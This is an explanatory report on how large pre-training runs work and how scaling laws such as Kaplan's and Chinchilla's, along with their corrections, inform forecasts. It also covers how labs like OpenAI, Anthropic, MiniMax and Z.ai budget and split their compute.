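# How large pre-training runs shape AI labs' strategy and forecasts of AI timelines

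## What a pre-training run is and why labs plan around it

A pre-training run is the costly first stage in making a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. During the run, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and everything the developer does afterwards starts from the resulting model.

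Few companies can afford pre-training runs for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, makes Claude. Google makes Gemini, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train their own models. MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese developers. People in the field call all of them labs, although they are businesses or parts of businesses.

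A lab has to commit chips, money and staff to a pre-training run before it knows what the run will yield, so pre-training involves strategy as much as engineering. Outsiders watch the runs because their size and results inform AI timelines, which are forecasts, ideally probability distributions, of when AI will reach some defined milestone.

### From a cluster to a finished model

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a deliberately simplified account of the process in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). A developer builds a large computer, uses it to pre-train a model on a large unstructured dataset, and then applies further techniques to draw out the model's latent abilities.

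The large computer is a cluster of thousands of chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), wired together to work on one calculation. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis and cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A single A100 would have needed more than six thousand years to do the same work.

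Lockwood writes in *frontier model* that engineers planning a run of this size first apply scaling laws, formulas fitted to smaller runs that predict how well a bigger one will do. Then they design the model, assemble the data and train. But the formulas predict an average error, and nobody knows exactly which abilities the new model has until people have trained and examined it.

To train the model, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it) to make the token that actually follows more likely. Training repeats this prediction and adjustment through trillions of tokens.

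Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. Each of these operations is a FLOP, and the total measures the size of the run. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes as much computation as training GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, about a million times, or running a standard laptop for 30 million years, according to Transformer. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on figures that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that December.

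A pre-training run produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. An Oakland University lecture page, *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, describes the base model as having language, facts and some latent reasoning ability, but no ability to follow instructions.

After pre-training, the developer usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model still predicts text, but the text now consists of curated examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described human experts reviewing and scoring the model's outputs in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen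 AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Labs have since put much of their effort into tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a test.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pre-training gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software through which a model uses tools) lets the model apply it. This division may be too neat, since Pachocki concedes that progress in algorithms can blur the line between the phases.

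### How labs measure a base model

A base model only predicts text, so developers test it by measuring its average error on text they held back from training. This error is called the pre-training loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token. From a marker for the start of the text, the model has to predict "I"; from "I" it has to predict "really"; and so on. For each step, look up the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next, and take the negative natural logarithm of it. The probabilities here are invented for illustration:

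| Right word | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The last column adds up to 7.82, and dividing by four gives a loss of 1.96. For a text of N tokens the formula is the same:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability given to the right token. Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes are expensive. A right word at probability 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the sum, while a right word at 0.001 adds 6.9. No model can bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero either, because "I really like" has many possible endings and nothing in the three words settles which one the writer chose.

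Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 7.1, so the model's predictions were on average about as uncertain as an even choice among seven words.

Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.48 and 2.14. OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which is more regular than talk about food, and this is probably the main reason both perplexities are far below the figure for the chocolate sentence. The improvement from 2.48 to 2.14 is small per token but compounds over a passage. The geometric average probability of the right token rises from 40% to 47%, so over 100 tokens the later model gives the true text a probability more than three million times higher.

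A loss figure means little unless we know the test text and how it was split into tokens. Suppose another lab's software splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and its model gives the two pieces together the same probability of 0.10. The sum is still 7.82, but it is now divided by five tokens, so the loss falls to 1.56 even though the model predicts the text no better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists differences in tokens and data among the obvious problems with comparing losses between labs.

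### Why the run dominates the plan

Chips and electricity have long lead times. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and calculates that the deals in its share prospectus total roughly $800 billion through 2036. Anthropic cannot simply cancel most of these deals. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company told investors in an earlier draft of the prospectus, which Reuters saw and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quoted. Some of the capacity it has reserved will arrive only between 2028 and 2031. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that the company lists chip shortages and delays in connecting data centres to the power grid among its risks.

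Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that Anthropic cannot serve its customers if its chips come late, and pays for idle machines if the chips come on time but the customers do not. A lab that signs a contract for 2028 capacity is also betting on how large a training run will be worth doing that year.

Even once a lab has the chips, a pre-training run competes with other uses for them. Labs distinguish research compute, the computing power used for experiments, generating data and training, from the computing power that serves customers. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months. That "would be pretty irresponsible", You told Transformer, because OpenAI needed the chips to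 answer users and run experiments. Labs have bought a great deal of hardware since then, but Anthropic, at least, has told investors that customer demand still exceeds the compute it has.

A disappointing run uses up months of this scarce time, and even a successful one does not always lead to a product. Anthropic had promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family, in 2024, but by November Amodei would say only that it would arrive at some point. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes two explanations given at the time. Bloomberg and The Information reported that the leading labs were disappointed with their recent large runs. SemiAnalysis claimed instead that the model had trained well, and that Anthropic kept it in-house to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge Sonnet's answers.

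The SemiAnalysis explanation at least makes commercial sense, since bigger models cost more to train and operate. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for the smaller 3.5 Sonnet. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. Either way, Anthropic had spent the resources for a large run and had no large new model to sell.

A run's start date also matters. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of its next pre-training run from November to January for safety and security reasons. He argued in an essay that a six-week delay is "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

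The base model also limits what the later stages can achieve, which gives labs a technical reason to plan around the run. Du et al. (2024) tested language models on 12 datasets and found that on certain tasks the models did no better than random guessing until their pre-training loss fell below a threshold. The threshold was the same for all of these tasks, and loss predicted performance regardless of model size or training data size. This matters for RL, which works by rewarding successes and so has nothing to reward if the base model never succeeds at a task.

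Still, the limit is loose. Pachocki himself notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, adds a great deal of ability without lowering the loss. Kaplan says much the same of large-scale RL. So a lab that wants a better model can pay for a larger pre-training run or for further training of its existing base model, and the right mix is far from obvious.

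### From a run to a forecast

FLOP and loss describe a pre-training run. To predict when AI will reach a milestone, forecasters must also choose the milestone and have measures that connect runs to abilities.

One such measure is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms since some base year. If today's methods need a tenth of the compute the base year's methods needed for the same result, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 10^27. Others are based on the finished model's performance. Epoch AI, which also estimates labs' compute use, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version called AECI. Another measure is a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

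METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates models for the labs, specializes in time horizons. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free access to the models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Two other organizations matter mainly for their forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, models the path to advanced AI step by step. One milestone in its model is the automated coder, an AI system that can do the coding work of an AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts as well as superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

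Recursive self-improvement, where AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human involvement, is the milestone that worries people most. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as also making it the core of Anthropic's strategy, under the name "closing the loop", and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. After watching the model with a loss of 0.76 solve problems in mathematics, Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. He is drawing an analogy between two fields, and he grants that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

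This report covers how the prospect of a large run, and then its result, changes what a lab builds, buys, releases and holds back. It also covers how people inside and outside the labs turn such results into AI timelines, and why their timelines differ. Both the labs' decisions and the timelines depend on how much anyone can know about a run before paying for it.

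## From GPT-3 to GPT-4: how scaling laws made training runs predictable

In January 2020, a team at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its developers enlarge the model, add training text and use more compute. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the work and Dario Amodei guided it; all three later co-founded Anthropic. The curve lets a lab estimate the loss a training run will reach before paying for the run. But the team's advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data was wrong, and several labs followed it in building very large models before anyone found the mistake.

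### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. For a fixed number of parameters, deep narrow models and shallow wide ones reached losses within a few percent of each other. Loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters. Each doubling cut it by about 5%, whether the model was small or large, as long as it had enough data. Ten times the compute, divided well between model size and data, cut the loss by about 11%.

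To see what dividing it well involves, count the operations. Processing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments afterwards takes about four more. So the compute for a training run is roughly

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With C fixed, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token. They concluded that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger and give it only about twice the data, stopping well before the model has learned all it could. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote.

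Later that year OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The models that followed at other labs mostly added parameters rather than training data. DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, trained its 280-billion-parameter Gopher on 300 billion tokens as well, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on slightly fewer.

Kaplan's team had noticed that their equations would eventually contradict each other. If data grew as slowly as they advised, the loss they predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss that so little data could support. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10^12 parameters and 9 × 10^23 FLOP, warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten either way, and described the point as many orders of magnitude away. Gopher took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so labs had come close to it within about two years.

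### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) revisited how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best division.

In the first method, the researchers trained models of various sizes for four different lengths each and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. At each budget, the loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point marks the best size. A smaller model cannot learn enough, and a larger one is trained on too little text. In the third, they fitted a single formula for the loss to all the runs.

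The three methods estimated that the best model size grows as C^a, where C is compute, with values for a of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Kaplan's value was 0.73. An exponent of 0.50 means that model size and data should grow equally, so with ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and train on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

By this estimate, Gopher was about four times too large for its compute budget. The team used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to score 63.4% in June 2023, and Chinchilla exceeded that more than a year early.

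The comparison was imperfect. Chinchilla had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and with over four times as much training text, it was more likely to have seen some of the test material. The team also had only these two runs at large scale. But in a smaller test at 10^21 FLOP, a model of the size they recommended also beat one of the size Kaplan's law recommended.

### Why the two laws disagreed

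Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's result favoured large models because of the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is. Developers usually lower it as a run goes on, but Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length. The loss partway through a long run is worse than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point. Hoffmann's team also pointed out that many of Kaplan's models were very small.

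Later work found that the small models mattered a great deal and the schedule little. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into the numbers a model works with. These are a tiny share of the parameters in a model the size of GPT-3, but they can be half the total in a model of 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate training curves for models in Kaplan's size range, counted parameters as Kaplan had, and got exponents between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

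Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's law on two datasets and then corrected its faults one by one. The faults were in how it counted the computation in the model's last layer, which overlaps with Pearce and Song's explanation, in the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and in optimizer settings that should have varied with model size. After these corrections, they too arrived at Chinchilla's law, and they found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential to it.

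So Hoffmann's team gave the right advice, but their explanation was partly wrong. The episode also shows the risk of forecasting from small runs. A choice of what to count looked harmless and even made Kaplan's curves tidier, but it cost labs money when they extrapolated from 1.5 billion parameters to several hundred billion.

### The formula, its constants and their correction

The formula from Hoffmann's third method is

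L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the pre-training loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion, so the compute is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The model term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. If the lab had ten times the compute and split it evenly, it would multiply both N and D by the square root of ten. That would mean 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, and the predicted loss would fall to about 1.86.

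Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that these constants were off. They did not have the original data, so they recovered about 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the published charts. The published formula fitted these runs badly for two reasons. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Its fitting software had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Members of the original team confirmed this.

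The early stop also explains why the paper gave a strangely narrow range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take some 600,000 training runs. Worse, the faulty constants implied a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained with 20. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They imply a best ratio of about 20, which agrees with the other two methods.

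The correction therefore left Chinchilla's advice standing. It does change the forecast, as the worked example shows:

| | Published constants, Chinchilla | Published, 10× compute | Corrected constants, Chinchilla | Corrected, 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Model term | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
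| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.07 with the published constants and by about 0.05, roughly a quarter less, with the corrected ones. The corrected constants also put Chinchilla much closer to the lowest loss the formula allows. Even a drop of 0.05, which looks tiny next to the cost of the compute, makes the true text about 150 times more probable over 100 tokens. The constants were fitted to one dataset and one way of splitting text into tokens, so another lab has to fit its own.

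### From small runs to GPT-4

Before committing to a large training run, a lab can forecast the model's loss by training a series of small models with the same recipe, fitting a curve to their losses, and extrapolating it to the compute budgets available. Twenty small runs, each using a thousandth of the final run's compute, add only 2% to the compute needed.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case. The company could not tune a model of GPT-4's size by trial and error, so it built its training methods to behave the same way at every scale. It then fitted the curve

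L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where c is again a floor and b is negative. The test text was OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. The forecast of GPT-4's final loss was highly accurate.

Although OpenAI used no partial results from the run, it made this forecast shortly after the run had started, so the forecast cannot have been the reason to start. It was useful as a check. If the loss of an expensive run drifts away from the forecast, engineers have reason to suspect a fault while they can still stop the run and fix it.

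*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta chose the size of its flagship model before training it. Meta trained small models at several fixed compute budgets, found the best size for each, as in Hoffmann's second method, and extrapolated to the flagship's budget. This led it to choose 405 billion parameters. Meta also forecast the flagship's benchmark scores.

Meta set its budget first and then used the scaling law to help divide it. Hoffmann and colleagues describe this as the usual order, since a lab often knows how many chips it has and for how long. The public record shows labs using scaling laws to choose a model's size and check a run's progress, but it contains much less about how they decide to spend ten times more. A reliable forecast presumably makes such an increase easier to approve because it removes the risk that the loss will barely move, but it doesn't show whether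 customers will pay for the lower loss.

The reliability of such forecasts depends heavily on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on Delphi, a suite of 88 runs from the Marin community that share one recipe. Each method was fitted using runs from a set of 81, which went up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and tested on seven larger ones. The largest test run used 10^23 FLOP, 333 times the compute of the largest run available for fitting. The average error was 0.149 for a plain Chinchilla fit, 0.018 for the Delphi team's own forecast, and 0.009 for the paper's method, which trains a second model to correct the Chinchilla fit. On the largest run, the error of the paper's method rose to 0.032.

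These losses were measured on different test text from Chinchilla's, so the comparison is rough, but tenfold compute lowered loss by only 0.05 to 0.07 in the worked example. A plain fit can miss by more than the improvement from tenfold compute, while a careful forecast misses by much less. A 10^23 FLOP run uses only a ten-thousandth of the compute of a 10^27 FLOP run.

Researchers also keep revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one whose error in predicting larger models is about a third of Chinchilla's on Farseer, a large public grid of training runs. But when both formulas can use the full grid, they do almost equally well on the runs furthest from the fitted data.

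### What the loss does not give

Kaplan's team warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. Six years later, Jakub Pachocki wrote for OpenAI that it had not been at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and it appears without warning in larger ones. They disagree about how many abilities are emergent. Sceptics think the way a test is scored often causes the apparent jump. Suppose a small model solves a programming problem once in 10,000 attempts, a larger one once in 100, and a still larger one half the time. On a test with one attempt per problem, the first two models score close to zero and the third scores about 50%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. Anyone who had counted successes over many thousands of attempts would have seen the ability improving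 before the third model.

OpenAI's second forecast for GPT-4 supports the sceptics. It covered HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the success rate follows a power law in compute, and it predicted GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

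But OpenAI had to leave out the 15 hardest problems, and the method needs problems that every model in the series solves at least once given enough attempts. It therefore works only for abilities that small models already show to some degree, because otherwise there are no points to fit a curve to. This may rule out the tasks on which Du and colleagues found that models did no better than guessing until they crossed a threshold. A lab learns where such a threshold lies only after some model has crossed it.

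Scores also do not always move in the expected direction. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well. A curve fitted to the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and no other option more than 0.25, so it scores a point. A larger model gives the right option 0.40 but one wrong option 0.45, and scores nothing, although it is more confident in the right answer. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict the probability of every wrong option as well as the right one.

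Meta forecast Llama 3's test score in two steps. It first predicted the model's loss on the test answers from compute. It then converted that loss into a score, using data from small models and from older models trained with more compute than the small ones. The older models supplied the upper part of the conversion curve, which a lab would lack if it were forecasting an ability that no existing model has.

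More recent results are encouraging within a narrow range. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits curves to the five smallest models in Pythia, a public family of models, and predicts how the three largest, with up to 12 billion parameters, perform on LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage. Adding a floor to the power law cut the average error from 22% to 6% on one version of the training data and from 22% to 10% on another. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with equal loss on held-out text did equally well on other tasks, whether they had trained on repeated or paraphrased text. This is good evidence that loss is informative about ability. But the models are small and the tasks are ones small models can do, so the results don't show that a lab could predict when its next model will be able to find security holes or prove new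 theorems.

### When labs depart from the law

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A lab that expects many customers also wants to limit the cost of serving them, because each token costs more to generate with a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues listed cheaper use among Chinchilla's advantages over Gopher.

By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla, with 35 billion parameters, needs about 3.6 trillion training tokens instead of 1.4 trillion to reach the same loss. That is about 104 tokens per parameter, and the training takes some 30% more compute. But serving a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the smaller model uses half as much compute for each one. After about 2.5 trillion served tokens, the compute saved in serving equals the extra compute used in training. Training a model past the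 compute-optimal point in this way is called overtraining, though it makes commercial sense for a model that will serve more tokens than that.

Overtraining makes forecasting harder. A lab can learn little about a model trained on 100 tokens per parameter from small runs that all used 20. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to runs with a fixed ratio and tested them on runs with other ratios. On those test runs, Chinchilla's formula explained an average of 78% of the variation in loss, and Kaplan's explained only 50%. A lab that plans to overtrain has to use unusual ratios in some of its small runs.

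It also uses up text faster, and the limited supply of text is the other reason to depart from the law. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs a model of about 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens, over forty times what Chinchilla was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model of 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. They added that more data would probably help only if it was of high quality, which shrinks the usable supply further. Higher-quality text also lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters, according to work by Bi and others that Besiroglu and colleagues cite.

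A lab short of fresh text can show the model the same text again, or have another model paraphrase it. Chinchilla's training already went through its Wikipedia data 3.4 times. But Hoffmann's formula assumes that nearly every token is new, and a model surely learns less from a page on the tenth reading than on the first. Researchers have therefore begun to fit scaling laws that account for repetition. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) tests one on four small problems, from recognising handwritten digits to predicting the text of simple stories, and on data from earlier language-model studies.

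*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* goes further with language models, giving a law that estimates how fast repeated text loses its value, depending on the model's size and the amount of data. The researchers fitted the law to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters, then used it to predict the loss of models with up to 600 million, some trained on 64 passes through their data. They conclude that it transfers cleanly to larger models. However, its typical error was about 8% of the loss, larger than the 3% to 4% improvement from ten times the compute in the worked example. The law is accurate enough to show whether another pass through the data is worthwhile, but not to forecast the result of a large run as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

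## How OpenAI, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai divide their compute

The small runs behind a scaling-law forecast add perhaps 2% to the compute for a final run, the run that produces a released model. But final runs can be a small share of what a lab spends on compute for research and development (R&D). Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind models such as GPT-4.5. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic training data (text written by other models), basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

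A lab can use a scaling law to predict how performance will change as it scales up an existing training recipe. Finding a better recipe takes far more compute than fitting a scaling law, because the lab has to try changes to the data, model design and training method, then check that the promising ones still help at larger scales.

OpenAI also used compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2024 at $6.8 billion. If the two figures cover the same spending, about 7% went to final training runs, 66% to other R&D and 27% to serving users.

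### Final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai

Labs rarely disclose how they split their compute, so OpenAI's split in 2024 could have been unusual. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending on R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both also publish most of their models, which let Denain and Wu estimate the cost of the final runs separately.

They started from the number of operations in each run and converted it to dollars:

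cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training, a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for most models, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. The cost ranges from $1.2 million at 35% and $1.50 to $5.6 million at 15% and $3.00.

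To carry this uncertainty through to the totals, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each draw used one utilisation and one price for all models, so an error in either does not average out across models. They also matched spending to models released a quarter later, because labs pay for development months before release.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
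| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video-generation model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because they could not also remove spending on Hailuo research from the total. Z.ai's share is probably a little too high, since its disclosed spending leaves out hardware it owns. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilisation in RL, 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The appendix's range would make RL considerably more expensive.

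None of this changes the main finding, because final runs would have to cost more than twice the estimate to make up half of MiniMax's R&D compute, and about four times the estimate at Z.ai. But these are shares of spending. Experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

### Does a follower need fewer experiments?

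If most of the money goes to finding out what works, a competitor that learns this from others should be able to spend much less. It can learn from publications and rumours, or study a leading model's behaviour to work out how it was built. It can also train on that model's outputs (distillation). Even knowing that something is possible saves a competitor from exploring dead ends.

Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude through over 13 million exchanges. Z.ai does not clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. The only sign that Z.ai distilled Claude is that its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude. This is very weak evidence, because GLM-5 could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

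Denain and Wu acknowledge that estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, cannot settle the question. The companies differ in their products as well as in their distance from the frontier, and excluding one family of video models nearly eliminates the gap between MiniMax and Z.ai.

Data from more companies would help, but the ratio of experimental compute to final training compute is a poor measure of how much followers save. Suppose a follower needs only a tenth of the leader's experimental compute and also trains its model with a tenth of the compute. Its ratio is the same as the leader's, even though it has done 90% less exploration. The gap in total R&D compute can be even larger than in this example, since MiniMax's budget was about one thirty-fifth of OpenAI's. A better measure would compare how much compute the leader and a later follower each needed to reach the same ability.

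### How much compute five developers have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) extends the picture to five large developers, though for most of them it gives only the total and not the split. The unit is the H100-equivalent: one Nvidia H100 chip, or however much of another chip performs as many 8-bit operations per second on paper. The estimates for December 2025 are:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
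|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (xAI, now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch estimates OpenAI's compute from its power use. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before, then divides the power by what each type of chip draws. The mix greatly affects the estimate because a megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or enough newer GB200 chips to equal about 1,210 H100s.

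Epoch checked its power estimate against one based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending and rental prices. The spending estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.64 million, very close to the power estimate. For the end of 2024 it is 506,000, while the power estimate is 384,000, so the earlier figure, and therefore the growth rate, is less certain.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker, because its power figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, its main rival, wrote for investors. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Epoch also estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, so a total of around a million is plausible. Nobody outside Google and Meta knows how those companies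 divide their chips between their AI labs and other work such as ranking adverts.

Epoch gives a compute split only for OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for R&D and half for serving users, a clear shift towards serving since 2024.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. It runs all its compute as one shared pool and does not explain how it decides who gets what, but its accounts allow a rough split. Tom's Hardware worked it out from the filed figures, in billions of dollars:

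| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
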